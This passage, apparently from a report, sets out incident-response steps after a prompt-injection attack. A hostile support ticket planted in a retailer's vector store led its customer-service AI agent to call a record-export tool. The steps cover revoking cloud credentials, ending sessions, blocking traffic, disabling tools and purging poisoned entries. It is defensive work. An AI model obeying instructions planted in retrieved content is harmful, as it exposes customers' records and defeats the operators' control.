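If staff who believe an attack is real stop the container first, copied AWS credentials, like those in AgentCorruption, would still work elsewhere, because AWS accepts valid, unexpired credentials even if the pod that obtained them no longer exists. Kubernetes would also normally start a replacement pod with the same role, and deleting the old pod could destroy evidence in its memory.

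Staff should therefore revoke credentials first. On AWS, they first remove the link between the role and the service account so that the pod can't obtain new credentials. Then they add a policy that refuses every session issued before that moment, which disables any copied credentials. If the attacker reached the metadata service, staff must also deal with the node's role, which may interrupt other programs on the machine.

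Podala Narasimha recommends preparing a single action that revokes the agent's cluster and cloud identities, shuts down its pods, isolates its network and ends its sessions. In that design, revoking the identities cuts off the agent even if a pod keeps running, because every route the agent can use depends on them. The retailer's staff would have to cancel the assistant's keys for outside services separately.

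The next step is to end active sessions, because a conversation that has already retrieved the hostile ticket still has the instruction in its context and could call the tool again. Staff should also cancel any pending approvals, since the attack may have requested them.

Blocking outbound traffic keeps code in the pod from sending data it has already read. The block has to cover DNS lookups and the three permitted destinations, because the attacker may be using one of them. It also stops the assistant from answering customers, since the application can't reach the model. It doesn't stop an attacker from using stolen credentials outside the retailer's network.

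Staff can then disable record export and any other dangerous tools. They need to do this in each tool's own code or permissions, because removing a tool from the list the model receives doesn't stop a forged call. With the export tool off, the assistant might safely resume answering questions from the manuals before the investigation ends.

Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend acting on credentials and sessions, outbound traffic, tools and data at the same time, which is faster if the company has automated the steps. They also want software to suspend an agent automatically when it crosses a set limit. But if the retailer connected this to a detector with 12 false alerts for every true one, most shutdowns would be mistakes. The retailer could instead disable only record export after a weak signal, and reserve a full shutdown for strong evidence, such as the role's credentials appearing outside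 the company's network.

Before returning the assistant to full service, staff have to check the vector store, and the assistant's memory if it has any, for planted text. The joined record shows which other conversations retrieved ticket 907, and staff can search for other tickets from customer 2214. They should remove the ticket from both the vector store and the source that the nightly job copies, or the job may add it again. They may also need to rebuild the index to remove deleted vectors. Without the joined record, staff would have to search the whole store for hidden instructions, and commercial filters missed nearly all of those in Shah's tests.
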